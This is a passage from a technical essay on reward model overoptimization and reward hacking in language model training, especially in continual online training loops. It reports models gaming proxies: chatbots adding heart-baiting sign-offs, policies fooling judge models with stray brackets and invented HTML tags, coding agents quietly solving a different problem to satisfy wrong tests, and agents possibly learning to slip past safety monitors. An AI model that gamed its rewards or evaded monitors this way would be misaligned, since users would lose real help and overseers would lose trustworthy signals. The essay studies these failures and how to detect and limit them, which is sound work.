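Larger proxies could be optimized further before the true reward began to fall. For reinforcement learning, α was about the same for all sizes, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. The peak's position depends exponentially on α/β, so a small drop in β moves it considerably. In the illustration, reducing β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from d = 4.5 to d = 10.3 and raises the peak gain from 1.8 to 3.1.

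More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did hardly better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, while training on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially. A team that trains a reward model on a rare outcome, such as written complaints, should therefore measure how much data it has by the number of distinct cases, not training passes.

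Gao and colleagues expected a larger policy to find the proxy's flaws sooner, but gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The larger policy gained less because it started out better. They tested only these two sizes, and later experiments have found effects of policy size in both directions.

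### Training directly on preferences

Some popular methods skip the reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) takes pairs of answers that people have compared and adjusts the policy to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied whether overoptimization still occurs when there is no separate reward model to exploit. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two similar methods. Their gold reward was how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to a human-written one.

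Performance rose and fell in the same way, and when the limit on KL divergence was loose, it peaked after only a quarter of the first pass through the data. The smallest model overoptimized most, almost from the start. The reinforcement learning formula fit the results with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic curve in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fit about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so the data don't favor the logarithmic form. *RePO* (2025) reports a good fit for another direct method, using the margin between preferred and rejected answers in place of d.

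A simple case from Rafailov and colleagues shows how this can happen without a reward model. Suppose the data for a prompt contain only two comparisons, and answer A wins one while answer B wins the other. DPO's loss is then lowest when the policy favors neither A nor B over the other. A policy that gives each of them half the time meets this condition, but so does one that always gives answer C, which nobody has rated. Real data leave an enormous number of possible answers unrated, and the comparisons don't prevent training from shifting probability to them.

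### A geometric explanation

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains why the true reward can rise and then fall as a policy is optimized for a proxy. It does this for Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of an agent that moves between states by choosing actions. The paper describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting less. This makes each policy a point in space, and the points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy's total reward is how far its point lies in that direction. The proxy and the true reward are two directions with some angle between them.

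Suppose a coding agent can vary how much it tests its edits, x, and how many reassuring comments it adds, y. Programmers are more likely to keep edits with more of either, so the proxy reward is x + y. The true reward is 2x − y, because tests catch bugs and the comments clutter the code. Starting from zero, the quickest way to increase the proxy is to raise x and y equally, and each unit of both adds 1 to the true reward. When x reaches its maximum of 1, the agent is testing everything and can only raise y. Each further unit of y adds 1 to the proxy and subtracts 1 from the true reward, which falls from its peak of 1 to zero by the time y reaches 2.

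If the angle between the directions of the proxy reward and the true reward is less than 90°, the true reward rises at first. It may fall once training reaches a boundary and has to move along it. This risk grows with more training, because training reaches more boundaries. The risk is smaller when the proxy is close to the true reward, because moving along a boundary is then more likely to improve both.

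This also yields a stopping rule. At each point, developers divide the proxy's current rise per unit of distance by the fastest rate at which it could ever rise. They stop when this ratio falls below sin θ, where θ is the largest angle they think possible between the proxy and the true reward. In the coding example, the ratio drops from 1 to 0.71 at the wall. If developers set θ to the real angle of about 72°, the threshold is 0.95 and training stops exactly at the peak. If they believe the angle is at most 30°, the threshold is 0.5 and training continues past the peak.

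Karwowski and colleagues tested all this in small artificial environments such as grids. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. The stopping rule prevented every such fall when given a correct bound on the angle, but it often stopped too soon and lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average. For a language model, the angle is unknown, and measuring how often the policy visits each state would take a great deal of computation.

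The 19.3% figure also illustrates that optimizing a flawed proxy doesn't always make the true reward rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists three other patterns: a steady rise, a fall from the start, and a fall followed by a rise. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which the true reward must eventually decline in best-of-n sampling.

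### Tests on newer models

A legal-reasoning model in *Better Call Reward* (2026) got worse early in training. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The reported KL divergence was still below 0.01 nats, far below the value at which the illustrative curve peaks. Gao and colleagues had anticipated something like this, noting that a small, well-aimed change to a policy can greatly alter its behavior. However, software for GRPO, the training method used here, often reports KL divergence per token. If this figure is per token, the divergence over a whole answer was much larger.

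*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a better explanation of why the gold reward at first rises roughly in proportion to d. It compares optimization to picking the best of many random draws. If gold scores are normally distributed, the best of n draws is at most about √(2 log n) standard deviations above average, and log n is close to the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling when n is large. The paper proves that no policy can gain more than √2 × d standard deviations, however good its reward model is. The formula for reinforcement learning exceeds this limit very close to the starting policy, below about 0.13 nats in the illustration, so it is unreliable for judging very small changes.

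Aouad and colleagues also repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. They found that the peak gain grows very slowly with the number of comparisons. They used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers that imitates reinforcement learning, without training a policy.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies against reward models that are themselves language models, which read two stories and name the better one. The gold judge has 32 billion parameters and was trained on Reddit votes, and the proxy judges have between 0.6 and 14 billion. Larger judges mostly produced better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy, which agrees with the 2022 result. The effect of policy size depended on whether the judge reasoned before giving a verdict.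 With judges that did, the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter one around step 130. With judges that answered straight away, larger policies did better, and several were still close to their best when the recorded runs ended at about step 460.

For developers choosing a reward model, the most useful finding from Raychev and colleagues is that a more accurate judge may not train a better policy. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that two reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons can withstand the same amount of optimization. In the newer experiment, reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test set at every size, but judges that answered straight away trained the better policy in seven of eight matched settings. Even among versions of one reasoning judge, the version with 79.2% accuracy was a better source of reward than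 a later one with 82.3%. However, the gold judge also answers straight away, so it may favor policies trained by similar judges. When a different judge compared the best outputs, it preferred the policies trained by judges that answered straight away in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance.

By contrast, *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) reports that proxies that agree more with experts generally withstand more optimization. Both findings could be true if the agreement that matters is on the policy's current outputs, which a fixed test set can't measure. In the same experiments, a proxy trained only to output a score was overoptimized within 200 steps, and this happened again after each update.

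### Live users, and what the labels leave out

Two companies have tested this kind of optimization on real users, and neither pushed far enough to find a peak in the outcome it was optimizing. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) trained reward models for the Chai chatbot app to predict whether a user would keep talking, then used best-of-n sampling to choose the chatbot's replies. Compared with n = 4, conversations were 6.9% longer with n = 8 and 13.6% longer with n = 16. These distances are small (d = 0.8, 1.1 and 1.4 for n = 4, 8 and 16), and the gains are roughly proportional to the change in d, as on the early part of Gao's curve. More training data and larger reward models helped here too. Ten times as much data added about 11 percentage points to the improvement in conversation length, and a reward model ten times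 larger added about 5.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's chatbot to earn the heart emoji, or "Love" reaction, that users can attach to a message. Their reward model predicts the chance of a Love. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with changes in the real rate of Loves. Those versions were not trained directly on Loves, so the correlation is little evidence of how well the reward model predicts Loves once a chatbot is optimized against it. The team then trained three versions that differed only in the weight on this reward. Compared with a weight of zero, a weight of 0.1 raised the rate of Loves among live users by 9.7%, and 0.3 raised it by 28%.

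Helpfulness scores from a separate reward model trained on expert judgments fell further as the weight increased, even though a plot of Loves against optimization looks like a success with no sign of a peak. Some over-optimized models also started signing off with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!", which encourage users to react with a heart but don't improve the answer.

A curve drawn against a gold reward model cannot show how far the labels diverge from what people want, because the gold model is right by definition. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. Their experiment covers only the gap between the reward model and the labels. They mention an earlier robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. The hand would still have failed to grasp the ball even if its reward model had matched the labels perfectly.

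Replacing human labels with real outcomes doesn't close the second gap. At Chai, a reward model that predicted whether users would keep talking lengthened conversations by 23.6% and increased the share of users still active after 30 days by 12.1%. Another reward model, which predicted whether users would ask for a different reply, lengthened conversations by only 3.6% but increased that share by 24.7%. Which model is better depends on which of these outcomes Chai uses to compare them, and neither outcome measures whether users are glad to have spent the time.

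## Early stopping and checkpoint selection when training has no end

In a finite training run, developers can limit overoptimization without predicting where the true reward will peak. They save checkpoints and score each one with a measure they trust more than the training reward. They can then end the run when that score starts to fall, which is called early stopping, or let the run finish and pick the checkpoint with the best score, which is called checkpoint selection.

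Early stopping and checkpoint selection both need a trusted measure that training doesn't optimize, tasks that stay the same long enough to compare versions, and the freedom to discard every version but the best. A finite run usually provides all three, but endless training weakens each of them.

### Trusted judgments are slow and expensive

The measure used to decide when to stop has to be separate from the reward, because the proxy reward keeps rising after the true reward has peaked. One option that needs no extra human judgments is to split the existing ones in two, train a reward model on each half, and use one model for training and the other only for deciding when to stop. Training never adjusts the policy to raise the second model's score, so the policy has less opportunity to exploit that model's errors. But if the people who labeled both halves preferred long answers, both models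 will score long answers higher. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also finds that many reward models become unreliable on new subjects, questions of a different difficulty and unfamiliar formats, all of which a training loop that runs for years will encounter.

Human judgments are safer but hard to get at this pace. A company that releases every five hours makes about 1,752 releases a year. Collecting 1,000 five-minute judgments of each release would take about 146,000 hours a year, or the work of some 73 full-time employees. Even then, nobody could tell within five hours whether the new code will be easy to maintain months later.

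Developers could instead test less often, but *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found in simulations that this makes stopping much less useful. Its rule ends a training job after the score on an outside evaluation drops twice in a row, and keeps the best checkpoint. In 60% of the simulated reinforcement learning jobs, quality peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell. In the rest, it improved until the end. Of the jobs the rule stopped, 98% were overoptimized, and it stopped 99% of the overoptimized jobs. Evaluating after every 5% of a job saved 24% of the planned computing time, while evaluating after every 30% saved less than 1%. When evaluations were very noisy, the share of stopped jobs that were overoptimized fell to 81%.

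These results come from artificial training curves in which healthy jobs never level off, but a loop that runs for years almost certainly will. If scores on a plateau vary only by chance, any three consecutive scores have a one-in-six chance of being in descending order. The two-drop rule would then stop a healthy loop after about eight evaluations on average, which is less than two days at one evaluation every five hours.

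A rule that requires clear progress would stop the loop even sooner. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) describes a method that alternates between updating the policy and the reward model, and stops when the new policy wins fewer than 60% of comparisons on a validation set. The new policy won 63.5% in the first round, and the rule ended training in the fourth. That threshold makes sense for a few large updates, but five hours of training will rarely produce a version that beats the last one 60% of the time.

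Developers also can't skip testing and stop at a point that was safe in an earlier run. According to *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), hacking can emerge at different points in different runs.

### The best checkpoint goes out of date

Suppose a coding assistant scored 80% on a trusted test in March and its successor scores 76% in June, with the tasks drawn each month from what programmers are asking for. The drop could be due to overoptimization, and the usual response to that is to go back to the March version. The tasks could also have become harder, for example because programmers switched to a new version of a library. Running the March version on the June tasks helps to tell which happened. If it scores only 71%, the tasks have become harder and the assistant has improved.

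To separate the two causes, developers have to run old and new versions on the same current tasks. This is practical for automated tests but much harder for outcomes that depend on live users, because developers would have to give some users an old version, and those users might have adapted their habits to the new one.

The comparison can also leave developers without a good choice. The March version might be free of a bad habit that later training introduced, but it has had no training on the new library. Going back to the last version that everyone trusts means losing everything the model has learned since. In a loop, that version may be months old, whereas the best checkpoint in a finite run is usually only hours or days old when developers choose it.

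### Discarded versions have already had users

Early stopping normally requires training past the best checkpoint, because developers can recognize a peak only after the score has fallen. Waiting for a second drop helps rule out noise. When an agent learns while deployed, users have already worked with the worse checkpoints by then.

With an evaluation every five hours, waiting for two drops takes ten hours. A service with as much traffic as Cursor Tab would answer about 170 million requests in that time. Restoring old weights doesn't remove bad code from anyone's project or the bad version's records from the training data. Developers have to find and exclude those records before training resumes, or the restored model may learn the same habit again.

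Developers can reduce the harm by releasing each version to a small share of users first. However, a smaller group produces fewer outcomes, so a drop of the same size takes longer to detect.

### Reusing a test suite wears it out

When developers choose among checkpoints, some of the winner's advantage is luck. Suppose a test suite has 1,000 tasks and an assistant passes 70% of them. The standard error, which is the typical size of a chance deviation, is

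√(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) ≈ 1.4 percentage points.

If 100 equally good checkpoints had independent errors, the top score would be about 3.6 points too high. Checkpoints from neighboring releases make many of the same mistakes, so the real effect is smaller, but the top score still overstates how good that checkpoint is.

A larger problem arises when later versions depend on earlier scores. Suppose coin flips determine the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions. A developer submits 100 random answer sheets and learns only whether each one scored above or below 50%. The developer reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, then takes a majority vote of all 100 sheets on each question. The combined sheet will score about 60%, compared with about 54% for the best of the original 100 sheets, even though nobody can expect to do better than 50% on new questions answered by the same coin.

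For k attempts at a test with n questions, the error from picking the best attempt grows roughly as √(log k / n), while the error from combining the attempts' results can grow as fast as √(k / n). In the worst case, then, supporting ten times as many attempts at the same error takes ten times as many questions. A release gate leaks information about the test much less efficiently than combining results does, because developers don't hold a vote among old versions. But each version that passes is the starting point for the next, so the errors from lucky passes can accumulate. More information leaks when engineers look at a failed test, change the training data and try again until a version passes.

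The number of tests also makes the pass mark hard to choose. A gate with a 5% chance of blocking a healthy version would block about 88 healthy versions a year. To cut this to one a year, the company would have to tolerate drops of up to about 3.3 standard errors instead of 1.6, and the gate would then miss drops that it used to catch.

Adding new tasks is the most direct way to fix an overused test suite. A company can also keep a second suite, run it rarely, hide its tasks from engineers, and check whether its scores still rise and fall with those of the first. If scores on the regular suite keep rising while scores on the hidden one stay flat, either repeated use has made the regular suite unreliable or the model has learned something specific to it.

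### Losses too small to notice

A test suite can also be in perfect condition and still miss a steady decline. Suppose each release loses 0.1% of the assistant's remaining quality and no test detects it. After a year, the assistant has

0.999^1,752 ≈ 0.17,

or about 17% of its original quality.

A loss of 0.1% from a 70% pass rate is 0.07 percentage points. The difference between two separate scores on 1,000 tasks has a standard error of about 2 points, so a gate set at two standard errors blocks only drops of more than about 4 points. Lowering that threshold to 0.07 points would take about 3.4 million tasks. Testing both versions on the same tasks makes the comparison more sensitive, because most results will be identical. If the versions differ on only 2% of tasks, about 160,000 tasks are enough, but that is still a very large test to run every five hours.

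This calculation is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that every release loses quality. If each release were equally likely to gain or lose 0.1%, the total change after a year would typically be only about 4%. A flaw in the reward, such as slightly favoring patches over proper fixes, is worrying because it pushes in the same direction every cycle.

Comparing each release with a fixed older version, instead of the one just before it, makes the decline much easier to see. In the example, the accumulated loss reaches 4 points after about 60 releases, or 12.5 days. This comparison requires no extra tasks, but it only helps with qualities that the suite measures, and the older version eventually becomes a poor standard as the work changes.

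### Can each cycle count as a short run?

A company with an online loop could reply that its training is a long series of finite runs. Each cycle starts with a version that passed its tests and trains it for a few hours. The new version must also pass before anyone uses it, as at Cursor. If something goes wrong, engineers restore the previous version and lose five hours of training.

This works well for sudden failures that the tests cover. If an update leaves the agent unable to call a tool, the gate will probably catch it. The cause is also easier to find than in a long run, because it must be in the last five hours of data or in a recent software change.

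A test of a single step may miss slow failures, such as the gradual decline in edits from Cursor's agent, because each version can look almost the same as the one before it. Each cycle in a loop also starts with whatever errors the last one left, whereas separate finite runs normally start from a base that hasn't been through the earlier runs.

A company could make the reply more convincing by occasionally returning to an old, thoroughly tested checkpoint and retraining it on the outcomes collected since. This would remove errors that entered because a checkpoint passed its tests by luck or because of a bug that engineers have since fixed. It would not remove a preference that the reward still reinforces, and training on the oldest of those outcomes could be unstable.

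### Letting a hacking detector decide when to stop

If trusted scores arrive too late, developers can look for signs of hacking in the model's outputs. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, built a detector for such signs into a reward model. Before scoring an answer, the reward model compresses it into 128 or 256 numbers. Training encourages it to keep only the information that helps predict human preferences, and so to drop details such as length that doesn't help with that prediction.

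The detector records how these lists are distributed for answers from the starting model. It then measures how far each new answer lies from that distribution, giving more weight to differences in directions where the original answers hardly vary. An answer counts as an outlier if a distance that large would occur less than 1% of the time among the original answers. The share of outliers is the warning signal. For four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this share stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. The outliers largely matched the answers that GPT-4 had labeled as reward hacking after checking for repetition, excessive caution and irrelevant content.

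Miao and colleagues used the signal to decide when to stop training Llama2-7B on an ordinary reward model. They had GPT-4 compare the resulting model with the starting model on two sets of prompts. Stopping early gave a substantially higher win rate than training to the end, and a higher one than training with a KL penalty.

The paper's more detailed win rates are for the new reward model without early stopping. On helpfulness prompts, Llama2-7B trained with the new reward model won 58.5% of comparisons against the same model trained with an ordinary reward model, and lost 13.9%. Against the ordinary reward model plus a KL penalty, it won 64.4% and lost 9.9%. But for Qwen2.5-7B on harmlessness prompts, the new reward model won 29.7% of comparisons against the KL penalty baseline and lost 37.8%.

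*InfoRM* (2024), an earlier version of the work, gives an explicit stopping rule for a similar detector. Training ends when the signal changes by more than ten times its average change so far. That suits the sudden jumps seen in these experiments, but it would miss a slow deterioration. If the signal rises by the same amount at every evaluation, each change equals the average and the rule never stops training.

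Comparing outputs with those of the original model also causes problems when training continues. Useful new behavior may look like an outlier because the original model never did it, especially after programmers' work has changed. Developers could update the comparison set with recent outputs, but if a bad habit has grown slowly, those outputs will contain it and the detector will treat it as normal. Hacks that look like ordinary behavior are even harder to detect, since a needless clarifying question may read just like a useful one. Miao and colleagues found that outliers reliably indicated hacking only in their own type of reward model, so a company can't simply add the detector to its existing reward model.

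### Models can keep optimizing after the weights are frozen

Stopping all weight updates doesn't necessarily stop a model from adapting to bad feedback. In-context reward hacking occurs when a model changes its behavior during a session to satisfy a flawed signal, at the expense of what the user wanted. For example, a coding agent that keeps editing until every test passes can make a correct program worse if one of the tests is wrong.

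Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this in *COBALT* on 184 programming problems. For each problem, they swapped the expected outputs of two of the feedback tests, which made both wrong. After each attempt, the model saw one test that its program failed and could revise the program. Separate, correct tests that the model couldn't see determined the score. A correct program fails only the two wrong tests, so a model that solved the problem immediately would then see only misleading feedback.

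Over eight revisions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 68.9% to 51.2%, although it kept improving when all the tests were correct. GPT-5 fell from 82.4% to 71.4% after one revision, then rose and fell as it made and reversed changes, and finished at 78.1%. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may be better at recognizing a wrong test. Most models rarely wrote the wrong answer directly into the program. More often, they decided they had misunderstood the problem and started solving a different one, which is harder for a reviewer to spot.

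Keeping the first program would have prevented the loss in this experiment, but it would have lost the gains from revision if the tests had been correct. An agent needs a trusted measure other than the tests to tell these two situations apart, just as developers need one to choose a checkpoint.

Reinforcement learning seems to increase hacking. Chen and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models to write and revise programs, and the number of hacked revisions rose from 61 to 196 for one and from 229 to 855 for the other. Part of this increase may come from the way they counted, because a revision qualified only if it also passed all the correct feedback tests, which a better model does more often. Adding examples with wrong tests to the training data cut the numbers to 119 and 85. The second model then improved from 47.7% to 50.5% over eight revisions, whereas without those examples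 it had fallen from 47.0% to 41.4%. It did slightly worse on a separate benchmark with correct tests, perhaps because it had become more reluctant to accept feedback.

An agent that keeps notes can also carry such an error into later sessions even when its weights don't change. Developers who want to freeze its behavior therefore have to freeze or clear its memory too, and they lose anything useful it had learned there.

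### Safety training is no longer the last step

Developers can finish training a model with safety training, then test the result before release. Since training ends there, later updates can't undo this work. Some researchers worry that developers will lose this advantage with agents that learn during deployment, because the latest update will come from a user's reaction or a completed sale, and nobody selected that data to keep the model safe.

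Updating an agent's weights after release makes earlier tests out of date. A long memory adds to the problem because evaluators can invent a memory for a test but would struggle to imitate months of events in which each decision led to the next. Filtering the original training data also becomes less useful, since an agent that keeps learning after release could pick up dangerous instructions that developers had removed, possibly in small pieces that each look harmless.

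Monitoring can also become part of the training signal. If an agent learns from which of its actions a monitor blocks, it may learn to do the same things in ways the monitor misses. Developers can avoid this by leaving blocked actions out of the training data. But agents could then learn to get themselves blocked to avoid a penalty, similar to the problem Cursor had with invalid tool calls.

Safety training could still come last if the company added some to every cycle, just before release. A loop would also let the company correct a newly discovered failure within hours. It is not known whether a small amount of safety training each time can offset continual pressure from the outcome reward. The company could also limit the fast loop to its own staff and release occasional snapshots to the public, with enough time to test each one properly. That would restore most of the conditions for early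 stopping, but the model would no longer learn from the public's reactions to its latest version, which was much of the reason for training it this way.

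## KL penalties when the model must keep changing

Early stopping works only if somebody notices the peak and acts on it. A KL penalty needs less attention because, once developers have set it, every update trades reward against distance from the reference policy. The penalty therefore looks well suited to a loop with no planned end.

Training with the penalty maximizes

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

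where π is the current policy, π_ref is the reference policy, and β is the penalty coefficient. The best possible policy for this objective has an exact formula, which *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) credits to a 2022 paper by Korbak and colleagues:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The formula multiplies the probability of each output y under the reference policy by e raised to the power of its reward divided by β. The constant Z makes the results add up to one.

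Take the assistant that edits 90% of the time and asks a question 10% of the time, and suppose the proxy reward is 0.2 higher for asking. With β at 0.1, the odds of asking rather than editing are multiplied by exp(2) ≈ 7.4, so the best policy asks 45% of the time. It asks 23% of the time with β at 0.2, and 86% with β at 0.05.

### What a fixed penalty guarantees

*Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that the penalized objective equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence from π to π*. Maximizing it means moving toward π*, which doesn't change unless the reference policy, the reward or β changes. Longer training can't improve the objective by going past π*. This is an advantage over training without a penalty, in which d kept growing roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

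The formula also limits how far π* can be from the reference policy. If the highest and lowest rewards differ by Δ, no output can be more than exp(Δ/β) times as likely under π* as under the reference, so the KL divergence is at most Δ/β. In the simplified version of Cursor Tab, the rewards range from −0.25 to 0.75, so Δ is 1. With β at 0.1, π* is at most 10 nats from the reference, however long the loop runs.

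None of this makes π* a good policy. Gao and colleagues varied the penalty in their gold-model experiment and found that the gold score leveled off earlier with a penalty. At any given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, so the gap between the two widened. They compare the effect to early stopping and warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. In a finite run, a penalty may therefore offer little advantage over stopping at the right time. In a loop, it would be much more useful if it kept limiting the policy's divergence while training continued.

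The penalty the software applies may also differ from the one in the formula, because the software estimates the KL divergence from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) reports that an estimate can be correct on average and still produce biased updates, some of which make training unstable. Developers should therefore measure how far the policy has moved instead of inferring it from β.

### Why a live model outgrows its reference

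Suppose a programming library changes after the developers freeze the reference policy, and the reference policy gives the correct new call a probability of one in a million. With β at 0.1 and rewards that differ by at most 1, training can multiply that probability by at most about 22,000. Even if the correct call always earns the full reward, the best policy makes it only about 2% of the time. Putting the library's documentation in the prompt would help, because the reference policy reads the same prompt. But the penalty restricts useful new skills as well as new ways to cheat. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on exploration during training, says the penalty keeps training stable but limits exploration.

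The usual remedy is to replace the reference with a newer version of the model. For one 32-billion-parameter model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports replacing the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. The coefficient was 0.001, which for rewards that differ by 1 would allow up to 1,000 nats of divergence even from a fixed reference. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also refreshes the reference periodically. Its reward favors short answers, and a model that changes too fast can learn to stop early and forget how to reason. The paper compares the moving reference to an anchor that follows progress without allowing a single large drift.

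Many small drifts can still add up to a large one. Suppose the developers of the coding assistant train it all the way to π*, make the result the new reference, and repeat, with β at 0.1 throughout:

| Cycle | Share of responses that ask a question | KL from the latest reference | KL from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 86% | 0.36 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.09 | 2.15 |

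The KL divergence that the developers measure from the latest reference falls from 0.41 nats in the first cycle to 0.09 in the third, while the assistant almost stops editing code. Each cycle multiplies the odds of asking by another factor of exp(2), so the third cycle ends where a single run with a third of the penalty would have ended. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) shows more generally that if the reference is reset to the current policy after each cycle, the best policy after i cycles with penalty coefficient β is the same as the best policy for a single run with coefficient β/i and the original reference. With one reset every five hours, a coefficient of 0.1 is equivalent to less than 0.0001 after a year.

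The policy's total distance from its starting point also depends on the direction of each shift. For two bell curves of the same width, the KL divergence is half the squared distance between their centers, measured in standard deviations. Ten equal shifts in one direction therefore produce 100 times the divergence of a single shift. In their analysis of repeated training, Gao and colleagues assume that d, the square root of the KL divergence, adds up across cycles. Under this assumption, if the divergence measured in each cycle is 4 nats (d = 2), then after ten cycles the policy is at d = 20, or 400 nats from where it began.

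If the cycles pushed the model in unrelated directions, the total would be closer to 40 nats. But a flaw in the reward pushes the same way each time, so 400 nats is the better guide to how far it can move the model. On the illustrative curve that peaks at 20 nats, with an unchanged reward model, the whole gain was gone by 148 nats. Ten cycles take about two days at five hours each.

### Evidence for resetting the reference

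Despite this, resets can improve training. Ackermann and colleagues trained four small models to summarize Reddit posts and used a larger reward model as the gold standard. They recorded how often it preferred the model's summary to an existing one:

| Model | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
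| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, they also tried weakening a fixed penalty, but no coefficient matched the resets. Since the two methods have the same theoretical optimum, the difference must come from the path training takes. After each reset, the reward rose quickly and then leveled off. As training continued, the policy settled into a region where small changes to its weights hardly affected the reward, and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's outputs.

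The advantage of resets mostly disappeared on a broader set of instructions, where they won 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2% of comparisons for three model sizes, against 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% for a fixed reference. All of these runs had a limited number of resets, so they aren't evidence for the 1,752 a year that a five-hour schedule would produce. A loop on that schedule may also never stay on the plateau long enough to benefit.

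Developers who reset the reference can also keep a frozen copy of the original release and measure divergence from it. This takes some extra computation and would have exposed the drift in the coding example by the second cycle. Deciding how much total drift to allow is harder, and depends on how much fresh data the reward model has about the new behavior.

### Recipes without a penalty

Some developers have dropped the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues report that the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams did so for tasks where a fixed rule scores the answer, while the Kimi team kept it for stability. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) also sets the penalty's coefficient to zero, on the grounds that the penalty can do harm when the reward is exact.

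That reasoning doesn't apply to outcomes such as kept edits, which are far from exact. Ackermann and colleagues trained the same models on grade-school math with two kinds of reward. When a rule checked the answers, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 72.9% accuracy without a penalty and 72.4% with one, and a 0.5-billion-parameter model did better without it (52.1% against 44.2%). They then replaced the rule with a small language model as judge. Without a penalty, the larger model's accuracy fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9%; with one, it rose to 55.5%. For the smaller model, the penalty made little difference (24.2% against 20.7%). Models trained without a penalty had learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags.

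The KL penalty may be needed even when the reward is exact. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without a penalty collapsed when the reward was sparse and came only at the end of a task, and its errors increased as training went on. A penalty on distance from the version of the model that had just produced the training data prevented this. That penalty limited how fast the model changed, which matters for stability, but not how much it could change in total.

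Ackermann and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with gradient regularization, which needs no reference model. It penalizes the policy when small changes to its weights would change the reward sharply. The idea is that hacks often sit on narrow peaks in the reward, where a particular format fools the judge. When the judge supplied the reward, this method raised accuracy to 67.8% for the larger model and 41.0% for the smaller one. It should suit a model that has to keep changing, since it doesn't hold the model near any earlier version. But Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that it may favor a hack that sits on a broad peak. Cursor's needless clarifying questions could well be such a hack, because the same trick works for almost any risky request.

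### Rewards with no effective ceiling

The limit of Δ/β holds only if the reward is bounded above and below. Rewards based on acceptance or rejection are bounded, but those based on sales figures may not be. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail completely when rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. With such a reward, some policy can exceed any target for average reward, however high, while keeping its KL divergence from the reference arbitrarily small.

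The proof constructs this policy by leaving almost all behavior alone and making one kind of extreme result slightly less rare. Suppose the chance that an output earns more than x is 1/x² for any x of at least 1. The average reward is then 2. The chance of exceeding one million is 10⁻¹², and outputs that do exceed it earn 2 million on average. Now raise that chance to 0.00005, or one in 20,000, and scale down everything else to make room. The new average is

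0.99995 × 2 + 0.00005 × 2,000,000 ≈ 102.

The KL divergence is

0.00005 × ln(0.00005/10⁻¹²) + 0.99995 × ln(0.99995) ≈ 0.00089 − 0.00005 ≈ 0.0008 nats.

With β at 0.1, the policy gains 100 points of reward and incurs a penalty of less than 0.0001. With a threshold of one billion, the penalty for the same gain is about 700 times smaller. In the formula for π*, the constant Z is infinite for a heavy-tailed reward, whatever the value of β. Training therefore has no best policy to converge to, so the main argument for the penalty no longer applies.

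If the chance of exceeding x fell exponentially instead, as exp(−x/2), the average reward would again be 2. But raising the chance of exceeding one million to 0.00005 would then require a KL divergence of about 25 nats, roughly 30,000 times larger than before, and would increase the average reward by only half as much.

Kwa and colleagues show that when only the errors in the reward have heavy tails, the proxy reward can rise without limit while the true reward stays where it started. For example, a sales agent might discover a rare way to book enormous orders that the customers later cancel. Even if it treated 19,999 out of 20,000 customers exactly as before, its average recorded revenue would rise sharply.

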